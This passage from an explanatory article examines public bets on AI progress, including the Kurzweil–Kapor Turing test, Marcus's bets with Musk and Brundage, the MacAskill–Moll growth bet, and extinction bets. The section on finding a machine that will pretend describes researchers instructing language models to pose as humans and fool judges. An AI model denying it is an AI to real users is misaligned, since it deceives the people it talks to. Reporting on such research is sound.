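The results weaken Kapor's argument about tacit knowledge. He expected questions about human experiences to expose the machine, but they were among the least effective ways to identify it. The researchers suggest that the models had read a great deal about experiences such as falling in love or feeling the wind on one's face, though a patient judge might still find gaps.

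In *AI has passed the Turing test*, Rao (2026) wrote in *The Week* that two language models had passed, the kind of announcement Kurzweil had predicted. *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026) puts several AIs and humans together in one test, whereas the bet calls for a single computer among three people. Nobody seems to have published a test that comes close to the bet's two-hour interviews.

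### Finding a machine that will pretend

Whoever calls a session chooses or provides the computer. Kurzweil could pick a commercial model, but AI companies generally train their models to be honest, including about being an AI. Still, Jones and Bergen needed only written instructions to make GPT-4.5, GPT-5 and Llama pose as people, and anyone can download Llama and retrain it. In the comments on Manifold's *AGI When?*, a market on when a machine will be able to pass a demanding Turing test, one trader argued that Kurzweil should lose by the letter of the rules because nobody would ever train an AI to lie well enough. That seems too pessimistic. However, it is harder to keep up the pretense through six hours of hostile questioning in each trial, two with each judge, and a company could refuse to let its best model take part.

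A judge might also identify a machine because it knows too much. Some of the most accurate verdicts in the experiments came from people who picked a candidate as human because it did not know something. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen said that the models won by making mistakes as a person would, and that the test increasingly measures "humanlikeness". If a judge identified a computer because it was obviously cleverer than the people, Kurzweil could fairly object that the machine had failed a test of human-level intelligence by exceeding that level.

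Kapor could fairly point out that his 2002 essay was about whether a computer could impersonate a person, and that Kurzweil himself wrote that a machine would need more than human intelligence to do so. The rules can be changed if they turn out to be unfair or to conflict with Turing's aim of detecting human-level intelligence. But while both men are available, both must agree to any change, so Kurzweil would need Kapor's consent for this one.

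### Forecasts and where the bet stands

Barnett (2020), in *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, put the bet to users of Metaculus, a website that combines people's probability estimates. On October 30, 2025, the combined forecast from 525 people gave a machine an 85% chance of passing in time. Traders on Manifold were much less confident. The market *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?* stood at 60% in July 2025, and the site's main market on the bet's version of the test fell from 58% in April 2025 to 52% in November.

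The wording explains some of the difference. The 60% market pays out for Kurzweil only if the Long Now Foundation announces that he has won, so traders must allow for a machine that could pass but never takes the test. But the two crowds disagreed even when asked the same thing. A Manifold market with the same title as Barnett's question stood at 55% in November 2025, according to the related markets listed with *Which AI model will first pass the Longbets version*.

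Part of that may be due to how the sites work. A Manifold trader who thinks the price is too low has to tie up play money, possibly until 2030, to correct it, whereas a Metaculus user can forecast without staking anything. The Metaculus figure also looks high beside another forecast on the same site, in which 175 people gave a median date of May 2029 for an AI to pass a long, informed and adversarial Turing test. That implies only slightly better than even odds by the end of that year. Forecasters may think the bet's test is much easier, but it is also long, with two hours for each candidate. All these forecasts predate the far more capable models of 2026.

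Neither man seems to have conceded or called for a test. Kurzweil still talks about machine intelligence in public. In Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (November 2026), he said that people had already put language and purpose inside a machine, but he did not mention the bet. He and Kapor could end the bet without a test by agreeing on who won.

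## Bets on AI among rationalists and effective altruists

Most people who bet on AI post an offer on a forum or on X, agree on the terms in the replies, and trust the loser to pay, rather than using an institution like Long Bets. These bets are most common among effective altruists and rationalists, a community that formed around the website LessWrong and whose members try to state their beliefs as probabilities.

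According to the Effective Altruism Forum's topic page *Betting*, people offer bets to show how strongly they hold a view, to find where they actually disagree, or to challenge a critic who seems insincere. Refusing a bet can also raise doubts about sincerity. In 2022, two forecasters offered generous terms to anyone who expected dangerous AI within a few years. Few accepted, and one reader wondered whether people believed what they had been saying. But a sincere person may refuse because they need the money now or expect it to be worthless by the time they win.

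Private bettors can choose any odds. If one person stakes $1,000 against another's $4,000, the first breaks even on average with a 20% chance of winning. This is the implied probability, which is a bettor's own stake divided by the sum of both stakes. Two people who both think an event is unlikely can therefore bet on it if one puts the chance above 20% and the other below.

Kaufman's *Long Term Bets* describes how he secures his own bets. With someone he trusts, he agrees on the terms and confirms them by email. This is the easiest method and the one he has used most. A shared investment account is more secure, but the other person could still cheat or disappear. Long Bets is his last resort, because he expects the foundation to get 41% of the pot on a 30-year bet. He also suggests that a friend of both bettors could invest the stakes and give everything to the winner's charity. The bets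 on AI described here mostly rely on trust alone.

### Gary Marcus's offer to Elon Musk

At the end of May 2022, Elon Musk said that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI as powerful and flexible as human intelligence, would probably arrive by 2029. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, offered to bet him $100,000 that it would not. Musk would win if AI could do three of five tasks Marcus had drawn up with the computer scientist Ernest Davis. The entrepreneur Vivek Wadhwa matched the stake, and others raised the pool to $500,000 (Wadhwa and Marcus 2022, *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong*). The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell had suggested Long Bets, according to Marcus's *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*. Kevin Kelly offered to host the bet beside Kapor and Kurzweil's, but Musk never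 replied.

| Task | Where it stands in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Watch a film and explain the characters, conflicts and motives | Probably met, though nobody has run an agreed test |
| Read a novel and answer questions that go beyond the literal text | Probably met, with the same caveat |
| Cook competently in any kitchen | Not met |
| Write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description | AI writes programs this long, but "reliably" bug-free is a very strict standard |
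| Turn any published mathematical proof into a form a computer can check | Close, and possibly met |

Around the end of 2024, forecasters on Metaculus' *Will AI be able to read a novel and reliably answer questions* put the chance of this happening before 2030 at 99%. The chances in related forecasts were 99% for the film task, 90% for the proofs task, and 96% for at least three of the five tasks. By May 2026, traders on Manifold put the proofs task at 83%, but their market requires AI to convert at least three quarters of the proofs that mathematicians post to the main preprint server in 2029. Six months later, Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* column reported that AI's ability to convert proofs was changing mathematics.

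Cooking is much further off. The roboticist Rodney Brooks told Marcus in 2026 that no humanoid robot in use came close to even 1% of a person's productivity. But Musk, who ignored the bet, would probably win it because he would not need the cooking task.

Wadhwa and Marcus argued that Musk should either bet or admit that he was guessing. In April 2024, when Musk predicted AI smarter than any single human by the end of 2025, Marcus offered him another bet, this time for $1 million, and the entrepreneur Damion Hankejh raised it to $10 million. Musk did not answer this offer either, and Marcus admitted in *Superhuman AGI is not nigh* that he would not have taken the bet in Musk's place. *2025 in AI predictions* rates Musk's forecast as mostly false. Musk has ignored one bet he would probably have won and another he would probably have lost, so his silence is poor evidence about either prediction.

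### Marcus against Miles Brundage

In December 2024, Marcus found an opponent in Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had left OpenAI that October. Brundage bet that AI would be able to do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. Marcus and Brundage set out the terms in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* The loser gives money to a charity the winner chooses, $2,000 if Marcus loses and $20,000 if Brundage does. Brundage therefore needs a 91% chance of winning to break even. The two men later added that the odds reflect Brundage's confidence, not Marcus's.

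Both have also promised to donate their full stakes whoever wins, and the winner chooses the charity, so the result decides only where the $22,000 goes. This does not change the break-even point, because if Brundage was going to give away $20,000 anyway, he risks control of that gift to gain control of another $2,000.

The film, novel, code and proofs tasks come from the offer to Musk. Marcus and Brundage left out cooking so that advances in robotics would not decide the bet. They added writing biographies and obituaries without invented facts, writing legal briefs without invented cases, and learning almost any new video game within hours. The hardest additions are writing Pulitzer-caliber books, writing Oscar-caliber screenplays and making Nobel-caliber scientific discoveries, all with little or no human involvement. Brundage needs AI to do at least one of these three to win, even if it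 can do the other seven tasks.

A panel that both men agree on will judge the bet. It can count a task that nobody has attempted if AI could have done it at modest cost, for example with $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks. Some tailoring is allowed, but not ten completely separate systems. After the mathematician Daniel Litt objected to the proofs task, the two men narrowed it to papers that build on results already in computer-checked libraries. AI would have to convert 20 out of 20 such papers.

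In January 2025 the 54 forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning. The judges do not seem to have scored any of the ten tasks yet. In *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, Marcus (2026) wrote in September that AI had solved "approximately zero" of them. Marcus has a stake in the bet and his count is harsh, but the insistence on reliability gives it some support. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* reports that AI scores 60 to 90% on professional tests that include legal reasoning, which is not good enough for legal work in which a lawyer must never cite an invented case.

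A month after Marcus wrote, OpenAI released an unreleased model's results on 372 open mathematics problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that the model fully solved 63% of them and that 42% came with complete proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. They consider at least three of the results worthy of a Fields Medal, the highest honor in mathematics. Brundage could reasonably ask the judges to count this as the Nobel-caliber discovery. Marcus could reply that mathematics is not science, or that solving a problem someone else posed is not "paradigm-shifting". Marcus (2026), in *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop*, thought the system might be a real step toward AGI or might not generalize beyond mathematics. If the judges accept it, Brundage could reach eight without a great novel or screenplay, but AI would then have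 to pass all seven other tasks.

### The bet on explosive growth

The philosopher William MacAskill, who helped to found effective altruism, and the economist Benjamin Moll agreed in August 2026 to bet on American economic growth. Under the terms in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), MacAskill wins if US GDP per person, adjusted for inflation, grows by at least 15% within a year at any time up to the end of 2033. He stakes $10,000 against Moll's $40,000, which implies a probability of 20%. Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen made the same bet against Andrew Ho, each staking $25,000 against his $100,000.

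Output per person usually grows by about 2% a year, so no ordinary boom would reach 15%, but a recovery from a deep recession might. If output falls from 100 to 85 and then returns to 100, it has grown by 17.6%, though people are no richer than before the recession. In spring 2021 American output was about 12% higher than a year earlier, mostly because the pandemic had shut down so much in 2020. The bettors therefore compare output per person in each quarter with its highest level in any quarter at least a year earlier. Moll posted this clause, which protects him from losing the bet because of a rebound.

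MacAskill posted the clause that only humans count as population. Without it, he could lose the bet during an enormous boom if official statistics counted millions of AI systems as people, because that could lower output per person. The bettors also agreed that if growth falls between 14.5% and 15.5%, they will wait for the government's third estimate, and that later revisions will not reopen the bet. They have not chosen an arbiter. MacAskill does not have to show that AI caused the growth.

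Only MacAskill's winnings would go to charity. Moll would send $40,000 to an organization working on AI safety or other existential risks, one that "he chooses", presumably meaning MacAskill. The other four would receive cash. All the sums are adjusted for inflation. The bet has no escrow and is described in its terms as "an honor commitment backed by reputation".

MacAskill may need to be more than 20% confident of winning. He wins only in a world that is changing extremely fast, where it may be too late for a donation to AI safety to help much. If he would otherwise give his stake to charity, and $1 does half as much good in that world as in an ordinary one, he needs a 33% chance of winning to break even.

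### Betting on extinction

Someone who bets on human extinction cannot collect if they are right, so no odds can make the bet attractive unless the person who expects humanity to survive pays first. In a bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, the economist Bryan Caplan paid at the start, and Yudkowsky owes him a larger sum if the world has not ended by January 1, 2030.

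In 2024, the effective altruist Vasco Grilo made a much bigger bet of this kind with Greg Colbourn, who expected AGI within five years and thought it about 90% likely to end in doom. Grilo puts the yearly risk of human extinction at about one in ten million. He gave €10,000 to PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of advanced AI. If Colbourn or any of his heirs are alive at the end of 2027, they owe €20,000, adjusted for inflation, to Grilo or an organization he names. Grilo planned to name The Humane League, an animal welfare charity.

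This is in effect a loan that Colbourn repays only if people survive. The debt doubles over about 3.67 years, which is equivalent to interest of about 21% a year on top of inflation. Grilo assumed that his money would otherwise earn 5% a year after inflation, which would turn €10,000 into about €12,000. He therefore gains if he can expect to get at least 60% of the repayment. Colbourn thought extinction by the deadline was about 50% likely, so he expected to repay €10,000 on average, the same amount that PauseAI received.

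Critics pointed out that an ordinary loan also goes unpaid if everyone dies. One estimated that Colbourn could borrow 10,000 elsewhere and repay about 15,000 four years later, which would be cheaper whatever he believed about AI. Colbourn answered that banks turn him down because his income is irregular, and that his cryptocurrency-backed loans cost around 10% a year, with no guarantee of that rate. He also wanted to show publicly how serious he was. These are fair reasons, but they mean the terms reflect his trouble getting credit and his wish for attention as well as his beliefs.

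Escrow would protect Grilo but defeat the purpose of the bet for Colbourn, who would have to lock up at least €20,000 to guarantee the repayment. Anyone with that much to spare could give PauseAI €10,000 and owe nothing. For now, Grilo is relying on Colbourn's promise to repay the debt, which is due in about a year.

Colbourn made a similar deal in 2025 with a forum user called bruce, who described it in *Legal template for conditional gift deed* (2025). bruce gave $5,000 to PauseAI US. In return Colbourn promised $3,125 in July 2026 and $4,375 in January 2028, both adjusted for inflation, as long as more than a billion biological humans are alive on each date. Although the total is only one and a half times the gift, the earlier payments make the interest almost the same as Grilo's, about 21% a year.

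They wrote the promise as a deed because, in English law and the systems based on it, a deed can bind someone who gets nothing in return. Courts in many places will not enforce a wager. bruce warned that the deed might not be enforceable either, since a judge might well treat the one-billion condition as a bet. The early installment also let bruce find out whether Colbourn would pay, though neither man seems to have said publicly whether he did.

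### How easy milestones lost a bet

In 2022, Matthew Barnett, who put the Turing-test bet to Metaculus, and Tamay Besiroglu, another AI forecaster, made a generous offer to bet in response to a post that gave a better than 30% chance that AI would become extremely dangerous within three to seven years. *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines* lists seven events, and they bet that no more than one would happen by January 1, 2026. Barnett later found mistakes in nearly all of the list.

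| Event | Barnett's later view |
|---|---|
| AI scores over 80% in every subject of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam | The trend pointed to over 90% within a few years |
| A lab trains one model with 10^30 operations or $1 billion of hardware | Computing power was doubling every six months |
| AI scores over 90% on MATH, a set of competition problems | About 80% of the problems were simple |
| AI scores over 80% on the hardest problems in APPS, a programming test | Incorrect programs could pass |
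| AI wins gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad | He had relied on an expert who may have exaggerated the difficulty |
| A robot unloads a dishwasher at nearly human speed | He still thought this one was hard |
| Tesla's self-driving software makes fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles | Most people drive farther than that in their lives |

The bet in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines* was for cash. One opponent staked $500 against $500 from Barnett's side, and another staked $1,500 against $500 on the same events happening by 2030. Barnett thought he would probably lose the 2030 bet, but at those odds he needed only a 25% chance of winning to break even. The paper also offered a series of two-year contracts, because people care less about results many years away.

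Barnett conceded in March 2023, before he thought he had lost, and Besiroglu conceded that December. Both paid, and one winner promised to spend the money on equipment for AI safety research. Later results showed that they were right to concede. Stanford HAI reports that AI won gold at the 2025 Olympiad, and *Hurtling through 2026* reports that several systems had perfect scores in 2026. About three years after the offer, a reader found that AI had passed all the benchmark and mathematics milestones, but not the dishwasher or Tesla ones.

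Critics of these bets say bettors choose claims that are easy to measure instead of the ones they disagree about. Barnett's bet is an example. A reader suggested that conceding should make him accept the short timeline in the post he had answered, but he mostly disagreed. His median date for AI to transform human life had moved from about 2070 to 2047 over the previous two years, which was still far later than the post implied. He had chosen benchmarks because people who expect a sudden leap in AI may expect little economic effect beforehand, so both sides could accept tests. The bettors in *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash* chose company revenues for a similar reason. One of them thought he would lose mainly if a company collapsed through fraud or internal turmoil, which would be weak evidence about demand for AI.

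Vaguer terms would not help much, since Kelly nearly lost to Sale over the word "close". The number of events required matters too. Barnett and Besiroglu lost if any two of their seven events happened, so the two easiest could decide the bet. Brundage needs eight tasks out of ten, so he loses if the three hardest are not achieved.

### What a stake can prove

Some readers told Barnett and Besiroglu that $1,000 was too little to show real conviction. Another reader replied that $1,000 had at times been nearly lifesaving for some people. But even someone who cares about the money can feign confidence cheaply with a small bet. For example, a person with a 40% chance of winning an even $500 bet loses only $100 on average.

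In 2025 Grilo bet the forecaster David Manheim $2,000 against $1,000 that American unemployment would stay below 8% in 2027. Manheim thought the odds were close to fair and mainly wanted his pessimism on record. Other forum users objected that such a bet reveals less than one that each side expects to profit from. It is a weaker test of conviction, but it still gives Manheim a dated forecast that anyone can check.

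Rich people can afford much larger bluffs. In 2023 the investor Balaji Srinivasan bet that Bitcoin would reach $1 million within 90 days, and conceded early. One effective altruist cited this as an example of buying publicity with a bad bet. The usual defense is that a rich person who bets badly pays whoever was right, and that the public sees them lose. This defense holds only if someone can afford to take the other side. A researcher who turns down a $100,000 bet may not have $100,000, so the refusal is weak evidence that they doubt their own view unless the challenger also offers a small stake.

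### Whether the loser will pay

The loser of an honor bet can always refuse to pay, as nearly happened with Kelly's bet. Barnett and Besiroglu paid years early, but they lost $500 bets in a community where they wanted to keep working. It is less clear that concern for his reputation would make Ho pay the $200,000 he would owe if he lost.

Reputation is an especially weak guarantee of repayment when the debtor expects the world to end. One critic argued that such a person might reasonably spend everything on preventing the disaster and worry about the debt only if everyone survived. Colbourn replied that he thought doom about 60% likely, not certain, and that this kind of short-term thinking had caused the problem. Before he paid, Grilo expected to receive about 90% of what he would be owed, partly because Colbourn wanted the money for a cause and not for himself.

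People who bet on rapid progress, by contrast, worry that the other side might not pay if AI radically changes the world. If they expect to be paid only 80% of the time when they win, but would always pay when they lose, they need a 56% chance of winning, rather than 50%, for an even bet to be worthwhile. Grilo's answer is to set a later deadline, which offsets the risk of not being paid by giving the event more time to happen.
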